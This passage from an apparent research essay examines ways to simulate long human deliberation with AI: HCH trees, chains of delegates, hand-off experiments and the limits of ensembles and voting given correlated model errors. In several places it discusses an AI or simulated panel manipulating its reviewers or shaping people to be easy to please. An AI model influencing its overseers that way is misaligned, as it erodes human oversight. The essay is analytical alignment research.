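A checkpoint meant to catch only gross corruption can also fail if the panel's arguments persuade reviewers that the corruption isn't gross. Carlsmith cites manipulation as a philosophical question on which a mistake could be catastrophic, because he finds it plausible that people, on reflection, care a great deal about not being manipulated. Manipulated reviewers might also overlook the panel's other mistakes. To guard against this, reviewers can list the conclusions they would refuse to act on, however good the case seemed, before they see any of the panel's arguments. They could revise the list, but only after a delay and with the agreement of people who had not heard the case.

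## Do short horizons and hand-offs keep the chain sound?

Reviewers would have an easier job if no simulated person thought for long enough to become strange. With a short horizon, each one works for, say, a day before answering or handing off to someone fresh. Developers can learn a lot about how people think over a day by recording thousands of them, so the number of complete demonstrations in Foster and his co-authors' guarantee is no longer zero. A fresh person also starts without the boredom, isolation or odd habits that someone might develop after sixty years inside a simulation.

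Two problems remain. A person who starts work in year 60 reads notes unlike anything the recorded people read, so the recordings may be a poor guide to what a real person would do with them. The risk of failure also accumulates over the 36,500 days in a century. If each day has some probability of going wrong in a way that nobody later repairs, keeping the total risk below 10% requires a daily probability below about 1 in 350,000. If developers compared 5,000 simulated days with real ones and found no failures, they could only rule out rates above about 1 in 1,700 with 95% confidence. So the simulation has to be accurate over a single day, and the people who take over also have to notice and repair what their predecessors got wrong.

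### A tree of people who each answer one question

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines a person called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the same machine. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an abbreviation that contains itself, as the process does. With a limit of one day per question, it could work like this:

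1. Hugh receives a question. If he can answer it in a day by himself, he does.
2. Otherwise he breaks it into smaller questions and puts each one to the machine.
3. The machine treats each smaller question as a new copy of Hugh would, with a day to spend and a machine of his own. That copy may break the question down further.
4. The answers come back up, and Hugh combines them into his own.

Suppose the question is how much weight a fish's interests deserve. Hugh might ask one copy whether fish feel pain and another whether pain matters equally in every animal. The copy working on fish pain might ask three others, one each about nerves, behaviour after injury, and the effect of painkillers. The copy reading about painkillers doesn't need to know that the original question is about ethics.

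Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. Since nobody can build a perfect imitation of Hugh, he also defined a version that uses an ordinary prediction algorithm. The algorithm predicts what a real person would say after reading the algorithm's own answers to the smaller questions. Each prediction is about one person on one day, so developers can test a sample of predictions by giving a real person the same question and the same answers to the smaller questions.

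The process only works if it ends. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and no one does any work, so the questions have to get smaller on the way down. One reader of Christiano's post asked whether HCH has a single answer. The reader suggested that a message could brainwash whoever reads it into returning the same message, and a tree in which every copy returned it would also fit the definition of HCH. Christiano agreed that several solutions can exist when the chain of questions doesn't end, and said that designers would have to rule out the bad ones.

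Another critic saw no reason to expect a large group of thinkers who each work briefly to resemble one person thinking for a long time. Defenders replied that the group need not literally resemble that person, as long as many copies of a non-expert can together do what an expert could. Their ability to do so depends on whether hard questions can be broken into pieces small enough for one turn.

Christiano guessed that such a tree, with ten levels of people who each have one day and can ask ten questions, might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. His guess also assumed that the people could pass one another references to stored material. A tree of that size contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. But all the copies on one level can work at the same time, so a fast enough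 computer would need only about ten days of simulated time. The tree uses far more computation than a single line of thinkers but finishes much sooner.

It also needs far fewer hand-offs in sequence, nine instead of 36,499. That does not guarantee fewer errors, because each person now relies on ten others. In an invented example, let ε be the chance that a person makes a mistake of their own, c the chance that a wrong answer from below leads them to a wrong answer, and q(n) the chance of a wrong answer at level n, counting from the bottom. If all these events are independent,

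q(n+1) = 1 − (1 − ε) × (1 − c × q(n))^10.

While q(n) is small, this is close to ε + 10c × q(n), which is the two-number model with a carry-over factor of 10c. With ε = 1% and c = 5%, the factor is 0.5, and after ten levels the top answer is wrong about 2% of the time. With c = 20%, the factor is 2, and the top answer is wrong about 82% of the time. People in the tree must therefore avoid being misled by at least nine out of ten wrong answers. This is hard for someone with one day, no background and ten reports on subjects they may not know.

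A very cautious Hugh would do better on this measure because he would believe less of what he read, but he would also get less done. Christiano described the same conflict and left open whether a prudent person could make the tree both capable and faithful to their own judgement.

### A chain of delegates

In the tree, nobody has more than a day to grow wiser. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, propose the opposite. They let people change for as long as they like, but ask each one to judge only the next day. Most of their report is about an unsolved problem, how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows about the consequences of its actions. The chain of delegates is a sketch of what people could do with such an AI if they had one:

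1. The AI considers many possible actions. For each one, it predicts who the person would be in 24 hours.
2. The person questions the AI about these possible successors and picks the one whose decisions they would trust most. If the AI predicts that the person will eat if it locks the door but miss a meal if it doesn't, the person will probably pick the successor who has eaten.
3. The AI predicts whom that successor would pick in turn, then whom the next one would pick, and so on through a very long chain.
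4. The AI takes the action that it expects the final delegate to like best.

The person can also delegate to somebody else, for example if they are about to die or know someone wiser, or to a machine. Early delegates can't evaluate the distant future, but later ones may have learned enough to do so. A person today can therefore have preferences about things they don't yet understand, by deferring to someone who will.

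Nobody lives through the chain before the AI acts. Christiano and colleagues write that the AI only has to realize that almost any future person would want safety and resources. So it protects people, acquires influence on their behalf and waits for them to decide what they want. The proposal assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy meanwhile is relatively easy, and that people are content with AI systems that mostly wait.

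In this design, only the judgement has a short horizon. Each day the delegate remembers the day before, so nobody has to read a predecessor's notes, but by year 60 the delegate has been thinking for sixty years.

Christiano and colleagues compare the chain to a bucket brigade, and accept that small errors at each link could make the whole chain go wrong. They consider this risk unavoidable, because people in ordinary life also choose, day by day, who they will be tomorrow. A delegate's error isn't drift if the person would have made the same error without any AI. The comparison with ordinary life is therefore a defence against the charge of drift, but it gives no reason to think that errors fade along the chain, or that the AI's presence leaves the people in it unchanged.

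### Putting a number on each link

In a related online discussion, Christiano suggested how a person could score the links. At short intervals, such as every hour, the person looks at who they have become and says what share of their value the change has cost, from 0% to 100%. Once they are wise enough to judge everything the AI has done, they give the outcome a final score V between 0 and 1. If l(i) is the loss in hour i, the AI's utility is

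U = V × (1 − l(1)) × (1 − l(2)) × … × (1 − l(n)).

Multiplying the hourly scores means that one disastrous hour, which scores zero, makes the whole utility zero. If the AI added the scores instead, thousands of good hours could make up for one in which it killed the person and replaced them with a robot accomplice.

The same property makes the rule very sensitive to small losses.

| Loss per hour | Share left after a year | Share left after a century |
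|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 42% | almost nothing |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 42% |
| 0.000012% | 99.9% | 90% |

To keep 90% over a century, the person can lose no more than about one part in eight million each hour, and no one can notice a loss that small. If people report any loss under 0.1% as zero, the score could stay at 100% while the true share halved every 29 days. Less frequent ratings help only a little. With one rating a year, the loss between ratings would have to stay below about 0.1%, which is still much too small for anyone to judge in themselves.

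Christiano saw many problems with combining the numbers this way. He was less interested in exact accounting than in catching interference. He hoped that any tampering serious enough to corrupt the person's final judgement would get a rating close to total loss in the hour it happened. Another participant worried about changes that stay hidden and build up. Christiano answered that the rater needs to understand everything relevant that the AI understands about what is happening to the person. For example, if the AI knows that a certain conversation will slowly make someone cruel, the rater has to be able to find that out. This requires getting an AI to report what it knows, which is still an unsolved problem.

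### Should the people be real or hypothetical?

Christiano's 2012 formalization relied on hypothetical people in an invented environment. One reason he gave for using living people instead was that the AI would mostly need predictions it has to make anyway. An AI that competes for power must predict its own future copies and the world they will act in, and predicting whether people nearby are safe and fed adds little to that. The delegates would also live normal lives, and ideally none of them would realize that they exist only to work out a utility function. Designers also would not have to define what people would have said under conditions that never occurred, such as a world without the AI.

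In exchange, the AI is no longer isolated from the people deliberating. It protects them and supplies what they need, so it has many opportunities to influence them. If it defined value as whatever they actually conclude, it would have an incentive to use those opportunities to make them easy to please. The hourly ratings and the daily choice of a delegate are meant to remove that incentive.

Wei Dai questioned whether the AI could make the predictions it would need. Each delegate picks the best successor from many possible worlds, so the chain may soon reach a person in a world the AI considers very unlikely. An AI gets little practice at predicting such people, because it only needs to predict probable futures to compete for power. Christiano replied that he would want people to delegate only to successors very similar to those who will really exist. This restriction is sensible, but it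 limits how much wiser a delegate can be than anyone the AI is likely to meet.

Dai also pointed out that the last delegate will be absorbed in their own life and problems. To get the delegate's opinion on what someone long ago should do, the AI might have to copy the delegate into a virtual room and explain the situation, and the copy would then know it was not in the real world. Christiano answered that nobody needs to ask about the past. Each delegate says only what they want their own future to look like, much as they would give instructions to an AI. If the AI finds it couldn't satisfy them in that future, it goes back and considers a different one.

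Christiano conceded that this cannot fully work. Suppose a delegate grows wiser and realizes that something in their past was a mistake. If they say so, the AI will choose a different path and they will never exist, so they may prefer to keep quiet. He thought other approaches had similar problems, some worse, but he did not know how to solve this one.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these discussions, argued for returning to simulated people at a later stage. He agreed that living humans have a great advantage because nobody has to build an imitation of them. An imitation must not take too much compute to run or have systematic tendencies that the original lacks, and only an exact copy clearly meets the second requirement. But once an AI can keep the world safe without corrupting anyone, he argued, people will have time to learn how to make efficient, faithful imitations. A simulated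 reflection could then have the benefits of a real one without taking as long or making anyone live through its mistakes. It could also run in isolation, so an AI that misjudged its result could correct itself by computing it more carefully. If the AI had already influenced living people, it would have changed the result.

Christiano also expected real people to move into emulations eventually, for the speed. He disagreed that the AI needs efficient imitations to reason about a reflection. Existing methods can make well-calibrated predictions of what someone will do using much less computing power than a brain, whereas a perfect imitation would probably need much more. Nesov replied that a useful prediction of someone's values has to contain something that makes decisions the way they do, or the predictor's own tendencies will determine the answer.

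Nesov seems right on that last point for detailed moral questions. The simulated Republicans and Koreans described earlier shifted largely in line with the leanings of the language models that predicted them. But Christiano's AI only has to predict that people want to stay safe and keep their options open, and a crude predictor can get that right. Nesov's proposal also starts from a world that a trustworthy AI already protects, so it is better understood as a second stage than as a rival to Christiano's. People could first delegate to their own near-future selves and later decide whether the imitations are good enough to take over.

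### A chain that every link approves

The first person in a chain approves only the first hand-off. Suppose each delegate rates how much a fish's suffering matters from 0 to 1, and accepts any successor whose rating is within 0.01 of their own. The chain can then go from 0.9 to 0.1 in 80 days with everyone's approval. Reviewers who compare each state only with the previous one can also miss gradual drift, but here the judge changes too. The delegate on day 79 gives fish a weight of 0.11 and sees nothing wrong with 0.10. If each delegate reports a loss of 0.1%, multiplying the scores still gives 92% at the end, though the first person might say that almost everything they cared about in the matter has gone.

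Some changes this large are learning, but Christiano and colleagues describe one that clearly isn't. A brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your life to making them. You were safe and well fed every day in between, and you can't point to a moment when anything bad happened, so you would have approved every link in the chain.

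The proposed defence doesn't require anyone to understand the manipulation. Before you watch the advertisement, you have no strong preference about which of many possible advertisements you see. The AI can predict who you would become after each one, and in nearly every case you would still find a world devoted to paperclips pretty bad. The marketer selected the one version of you who disagrees, so the AI should give that version little weight.

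This works against influences that are rare and deliberate, but it gives the wrong answer when the normal outcome is the rare one. In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, people stay sane only in a certain kind of air, and any other mixture slowly drives them mad without obvious symptoms. An AI that considered many possible atmospheres would find that most lead to madness, and would treat the sane conclusion as the suspicious exception. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a preference for conditions like those humans are adapted to. Every simulated deliberator is in unfamiliar conditions, so this preference favours living people over copies and slow change over fast.

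The defence also requires the AI to predict what would have happened if other people, including the marketer, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could get such answers from an AI, and that this may remain an open problem even if the AI reports honestly on everything else.

### What people lose when they take turns

When each turn goes to a new person, that person must also be able to continue the work. Ought, a research organization that studied whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces, tested this in 2018 with a relay. Players worked on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed the work to someone who had not seen it before. The organizers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes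 for a puzzle.

Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, solving four. The attempts came to about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per puzzle on average, which might not have been enough for one person working alone on the harder ones. Some players also lacked the skill to solve such puzzles at all, and Ought did not run a proper comparison with solo work. The solution rate is therefore weak evidence about hand-offs, and the records of what went wrong are more useful.

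In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one puzzle. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code recorded a number's first digit incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, and each player's ten minutes was too short to learn both. This is direct evidence against the hope that a new person will naturally notice the previous person's errors.

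One player remembered opening a ten-page document of failed attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn just to read. The same player got furthest when someone had left a self-contained job. On a puzzle about prime numbers, for example, an earlier player asked in the notes for a fast way to test whether a number is prime. That job took ten minutes and required no knowledge of the rest of the puzzle. Ought found that players needed several attempts to learn to spend part of their turn preparing the next one. It also recommended writing tests for each finished part, so that a later player could find a mistake without reading everything.

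Ought's tests of tree-shaped work had similar results. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each person saw only one small piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. Ought thought the groups could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, and that the 90-second limit may have made the work frantic and therefore harder. It judged the method neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard to make work, and warned that these sessions had probably not reached the hardest part.

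### When AI agents take over half-finished work

Human players vary in skill, which makes it difficult to separate a bad hand-off from a bad player. KC and Budathoki (2026) avoided this problem in *Handoff Debt* by using AI agents, which they could restart from the same point. They had an agent begin work on 75 software problems and interrupted it at up to three moments: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This gave 181 points at which a successor could take over. The successor received the half-changed files, either alone or with one of three kinds of record. Three models each tried every combination, for 2,172 runs in all.

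The results for one of the models, Qwen, taking over from another copy of itself were as follows.

| What the successor received | Typical number of actions and observations | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and a complete log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and a free-form summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and notes under fixed headings | 55 | 50.8% |

Without a record, the successors spent much of their effort working out what their predecessor had done and why. KC and Budathoki call this extra effort handoff debt. It was largest after a failed test, because the files did not show what the predecessor had tried. With any kind of record, all three models needed 20% to 59% fewer steps.

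The effect on success was smaller. The complete log raised the solution rate for all three models, by 6 to 15 percentage points. The two kinds of notes clearly helped only one model, Devstral, and the gains for the others could have been chance. The overall rates include 61 hand-off points where the first agent had already solved the problem and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. At the 110 hand-off points where work remained, successors with only the files finished 14% to 24% of the problems, and the best kind of record raised this to between 24% and 28%. Notes slightly lowered one model's success rate there. KC and Budathoki observe that notes can do harm when they leave out crucial evidence or when the successor trusts the predecessor's interpretation too much.

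KC and Budathoki compared kinds of hand-off only with one another, not with an uninterrupted agent, so their results do not show how much the interruption itself reduced performance. The models were fairly small, and larger ones might recover better. A more important difference is that a successor who inherits a wrong idea about a program can run the program and see it fail, but has no similar test for a wrong idea about fish.

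This suggests a trade-off in how much a simulated deliberation should pass on. If the panel hands over only its conclusion that fish matter little, the next group won't know which objections the panel considered, and will either repeat the work or make mistakes the panel had avoided. That raises the per-step error b. If the panel hands over its full reasoning, the next group will probably adopt the errors in it, which raises the carry-over factor a. Passing on the complete log gave the best results in the software experiments, where tests could expose inherited errors. Without tests, a designer might give some successor groups the full record and others only the question and the evidence, then look at where they disagree.

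### Catching up, and ideas that take longer than a turn

If a turn lasts t hours and the new person needs s hours to catch up, only (t − s)/t of the turn goes into new thinking. A relay player who spends eight minutes of a ten-minute turn reading has a fifth of it left for new thinking. With eight-hour turns and two hours of reading, a century of new thinking takes 133 years of simulated time. With six hours of reading, it takes 400.

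The record also has to stay short. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 30,000 words in two hours, about a third of a typical book. A panel that has deliberated for sixty years would have to fit everything the next person needs into that space. Some turns would have to go entirely to rewriting and shortening the notes, as a few relay players suggested. This is intellectual work, and it can introduce errors, because whoever shortens the record decides which objections the next generation will hear about. In the two-number model, that editor can be a larger source of b than anyone who works on the question itself.

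Good notes can't help if an idea takes longer than a turn to understand. When Christiano guessed that his tree could discover general relativity, the reader who had asked him about it replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. Someone has to see which calculation is worth doing, and that may take a person who has thought about the subject for months, even if the tree could then carry out the calculation correctly without anyone in it understanding the whole.

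Moral ideas may be even harder to divide. If the organizers of America in One Room had replaced everyone each morning and given the newcomers a summary, opinions might have moved much less, since information without discussion had little effect at earlier events. A person whose view of fish would change after a year of caring for them can't convey that experience in 30,000 words. The panel would miss a change of mind that the real people would have had. That is also drift, even if each day's thinking was accurate. Designers could allow a year for questions like this, but they would need recordings of people thinking for a year, and they chose a short horizon because such recordings hardly exist.

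## Does averaging over many simulated deliberators remove the error?

A designer who can't make one simulated person accurate enough may hope that the errors of many will cancel out. The designer can run the whole deliberation 100 times and average the final conclusions, have the deliberators vote after every step so that they all continue from the winning answer, or keep the runs separate and treat disagreement between them as a warning. How well these methods work depends on how often the deliberators make the same mistakes.

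### How much averaging can remove

Suppose each of n deliberators has an error that averages zero over many questions and has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two deliberators' errors. It is 0 if one error gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

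If the errors of n simulated deliberators each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error approaches ρσ² instead of zero as n grows. The typical error is the square root of this variance. With ρ = 0.3, averaging 100 deliberators leaves 55% of one deliberator's typical error, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. An ensemble's effective size, the number of independent deliberators whose average would be equally accurate, is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ.

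| Correlation | Error left with 10 deliberators | With 100 | With 1,000 | Largest possible effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 3% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 55% | 3.3 |
| 0.56 | 78% | 75% | 75% | 1.8 |

The formula leaves out errors that go in the same direction on every question, which averaging does not reduce at all.

Even modest correlation between deliberators' errors removes most of the benefit of averaging over a long deliberation. If each year's new error of 0.01 in the running example (a = 1.05) is equally likely to go in either direction, the typical drift of a single deliberator passes 1 in year 72. Averaging 100 deliberators delays this to year 119 if their errors are independent, but only to year 84 if ρ = 0.3.

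### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance of choosing it. If that chance is above one half, adding voters brings the majority's chance of being right closer to certainty. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

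Independence here means that once you know the correct answer, knowing one person's vote doesn't help you predict another's. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real juries usually fail this condition because all the jurors rely on the same evidence. If a forged letter incriminates an innocent man, adding more jurors who read that letter only makes his conviction more likely.

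Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises, independence and competence. The forged letter illustrates it. Among trials with such a letter, the jurors' votes may well be independent, but each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Across all trials, the average juror may be competent, but the votes are no longer independent.

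Simulated deliberators that run on one language model have the same training text and the same learned habits of reasoning.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

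The variance formula needs a correlation, which this agreement rate is not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human readers. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, which gave the nine models an effective size of 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 2.6.

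If the nine models had made their errors independently, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models agreed on 319 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Kohli sorted the pairs by how much the human readers disagreed and found that some pairs being harder for everyone explained only a small part of the shortfall.

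Newer models seem no better in this respect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of examples, about the safety of chatbot answers, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. This second result is more worrying for simulated deliberation because judging safety is closer to answering a moral question.

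All these tests involve short judgements, so they don't measure ρ for people who deliberate for years. Longer reasoning might not lower ρ. When Kohli's models reasoned in writing before they answered, their correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

### Do different models, personas or people help?

The simplest ensemble runs one model many times, but nearly every run can settle on the same tempting wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that on difficult science questions, the share of wrong consensus among repeated answers was 42–60%. A calculation that treated all questions as equally hard predicted at most 0.6% in three of the four tests.

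Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's experiment, the correlation was about 0.44 between models in the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Mixing strong and weak models works better, because they tend to fail on different questions. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group's effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Deciding by vote, the mixed group was right less often than the three most accurate models alone on general chatbot answers (91.5% against 93.3%), but more often on the safety examples (71.3% against 68.0%).

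There is also evidence for combining models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models can identify correct answers better than a model specially trained to grade reasoning, and treats the independence of their errors as the deciding factor. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine 15 models' probability estimates. The program tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's own accuracy had little effect on its weight. When choosing simulated deliberators, designers should therefore consider how much the models' errors overlap as well as how accurate each model is.

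A designer can also give one model different personas. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 personas on three models by having them decide which of two stories was more like a third. Some, such as a postcolonial critic, had an explicit method of interpretation, and others, such as a taxi driver, were ordinary characters. Errors were less correlated among the personas with a method (0.39) than among the others (0.46). The personas with a method were slightly less accurate individually, but their majority vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% against 75.3%).

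A persona's effect depends heavily on the material. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) used skeptic, advocate and domain-expert personas. The correlation between the skeptic's errors and the advocate's ranged from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another, where the two judged almost identically.

Basing each deliberator on a different real person should change more than a one-line persona does. But the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' mega-study, each based on a different person, still shared many errors. Using different source people probably removes some of the random error, but a designer also needs models with different leanings, and current models from different companies share many leanings.

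### Voting at every step

In the two-number model, averaging the deliberators every year gives the same drift as averaging them once at the end, because the model only adds and multiplies. Voting can do better, since if the deliberators choose among distinct answers and the right one wins, no error carries over to the next step.

Christiano proposed a version of this in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. His worry was that a group of agents can be less reliable than its members. If one bad answer is enough to spoil the group's work, ten agents that each fail 1% of the time will fail together almost 10% of the time. So before anyone relies on an agent's decision, he would replace that agent with three:

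1. Draw three agents and let them talk for a while.
2. Have each one propose an action.
3. Let each one approve as many of the proposals as it likes.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Suppose each of three agents independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted. Two or more are corrupted only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is corrupted 2.9% of the time, and the outcome then depends on whether the two sound agents can recognize each other's proposals as good. If they can't, and the group in effect picks at random, the overall risk of adopting a corrupted agent's proposal is still about 1%. If they let the bad proposal through only one time in ten, the risk falls to about 0.3%.

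Ordinary computers use a simpler scheme, running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. Christiano pointed out that this relies on there being a single right answer for the working copies to agree on. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with different good answers can't recognize each other, a vote can't reduce the risk of a bad answer below 1%.

Correcting errors is harder still when the agents must make a sequence of decisions. Three sound agents may propose different first steps because they have different plans. Once the group picks one step, only the agent with that plan knows how to continue, and the other two can no longer correct it. Christiano answered that the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on. He also assumed that they have roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer corrupted agent could mislead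 the other two. Criticizing proposals also leaves the agents less time to work on the question.

One reader objected that voting makes things worse on any question where an agent is likely to fail. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the same result for jurors who are each more likely to be wrong than right. Reliability amplification protects against rare corruption that affects only some agents, so it does not protect against a bias that all the simulated people inherit from one model.

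### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how well step-by-step voting can work in good conditions. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

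The system had three parts:

1. Each call to the language model makes only one move. The model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the position that results.
2. For each move, the system keeps asking for answers until one has k more votes than any other.
3. The system discards any answer that is very long or in the wrong format, because such answers are often a sign that the model has become confused.

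Let p be the probability that a single answer is right, and suppose it competes with just one wrong alternative. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 99%, a single run through the million moves has almost no chance of avoiding every error. A lead of k = 3 raises the chance of a perfect solution to 34%, and k = 4 raises it to 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computation grows in proportion to s × ln s.

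This requires splitting the task into single moves. If each call made 1,000 moves, two calls would almost never agree on all of them, and at p = 99% the formula gives a cost more than 10,000 times as high.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, with k = 3. Every move was correct. The first three votes settled most moves, though one took 18 rounds. Some moves had much higher error rates than others for no obvious reason, and the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding the confused answers reduced these double errors.

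### Why a moral question is a harder case

Every step of the puzzle has a right answer that anyone can check. The prompt gave the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this kind of execution from insight, and left steps that require insight for future work. The position of the 20 disks fits on a line or two and contains everything the next call needs, whereas a panel in year 60 of a debate about animals has no such complete description to pass on.

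Voting also requires identical answers, and two simulated people will rarely express the same view of fish in the same words. A designer could use another model to group similar answers, but that model would then determine which differences matter.

Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists. Some philosophers deny that moral questions have objectively correct answers. A simulated deliberation requires a weaker assumption, because its target is what the real people would conclude. But that target may be a wide range of conclusions, and nobody can observe it.

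The most serious difference is that the model's most likely answer may be wrong, in which case more voting makes the panel wrong more often. Suppose 60% of the model's answers to a question follow its own leaning and 40% match what the real people would think. If voting continues until one answer is ahead by three, the panel chooses the model's leaning 77% of the time. If it continues until one is ahead by ten, that rises to 98%.

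Letting the deliberators argue first does not restore the guarantee. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of error correction for groups of AI agents and finds that the puzzle-solving system fits its general pattern. But the theory excludes general debate between models because debate messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

Voting on each step of an argument can produce a conclusion that most of the deliberators reject, a problem known as the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three deliberators agree that sport fishing is wrong if and only if fish feel pain and their pain matters as much as ours. One accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the step-by-step vote concludes that sport fishing is wrong, although two of the three deliberators reject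 that conclusion.

| Deliberator | Do fish feel pain? | Does their pain matter as much? | Is sport fishing wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The panel concludes that sport fishing is wrong if it votes on each premise and builds on the results, but it concludes the opposite if each deliberator reasons to a conclusion before a single vote. Nobody has made a mistake, so better simulations would not remove the conflict. The designer has to choose a procedure, and in a long deliberation that choice could come up thousands of times.

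### What it means when runs disagree

Suppose 100 runs of the deliberation give fish moral weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The spread could come from randomness in the model's word sampling, or from the path each run took, such as which arguments came up first. Or the simulated people could disagree because the real people would.

Designers can separate the sources of variation by changing one thing at a time. They can rerun one simulated person with the same reading, then with the same reading in a different order, and then run different simulated people. They should also compare the results with real people where they can. Real people don't always repeat their survey answers, so a simulated person who gives the same answer every time is too consistent.

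Averaging is the right way to handle noise, but it is a doubtful remedy when a person's conclusion depends on the order in which she reads the arguments. If she could end up with either of two coherent views depending on what she read first, a position halfway between them may have no argument to support it, and she might never have reached it herself.

When people really disagree, averaging hides the disagreement. If half give fish a weight of 0.1 and half 0.9, the average of 0.5 is nobody's view. How to handle such a split is a political question, and averaging settles it without discussion. In Leike's proposal, the simulated people look for a compromise or hold a vote, which at least makes the choice visible. A designer could also report the whole range of conclusions and leave the decision to living people.

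Reporting the range of simulated answers is useful only if it resembles the range of human answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three sets of questions about language on which people often disagree, and compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of human answers. The models reproduced the human spread about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than four people.

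A majority vote can also overrule a minority that has noticed something the majority missed. In Upravitelev and colleagues' experiment, a critic concerned with gender and a feminist literary critic were among the least accurate personas. The researchers suggest that these personas may have paid attention to features that didn't matter for the task, or may have found valid readings that the answer key left out. A majority vote would overrule them in either case. On a simulated panel, it would also overrule the conservative rancher who worries about fish.

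Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't. A split is therefore a good reason to look more closely, perhaps by asking real people.

### The cost in computation

An ensemble mainly uses computation. It needs almost no time from real people and takes little longer than a single run, because the runs can happen in parallel. At the pace of the Korean discussions, one panel makes about four million contributions in a simulated century, and 100 panels make 400 million. With ρ = 0.3, going from 10 panels to 100 takes ten times as much computation but reduces the typical error only from 61% to 55% of a single panel's.

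The computation needed to vote on every contribution depends on how often a single answer is right. Meyerson and colleagues' formulas give the following figures for a 90% chance of getting all four million contributions right, if errors are independent and each contribution has one right answer.

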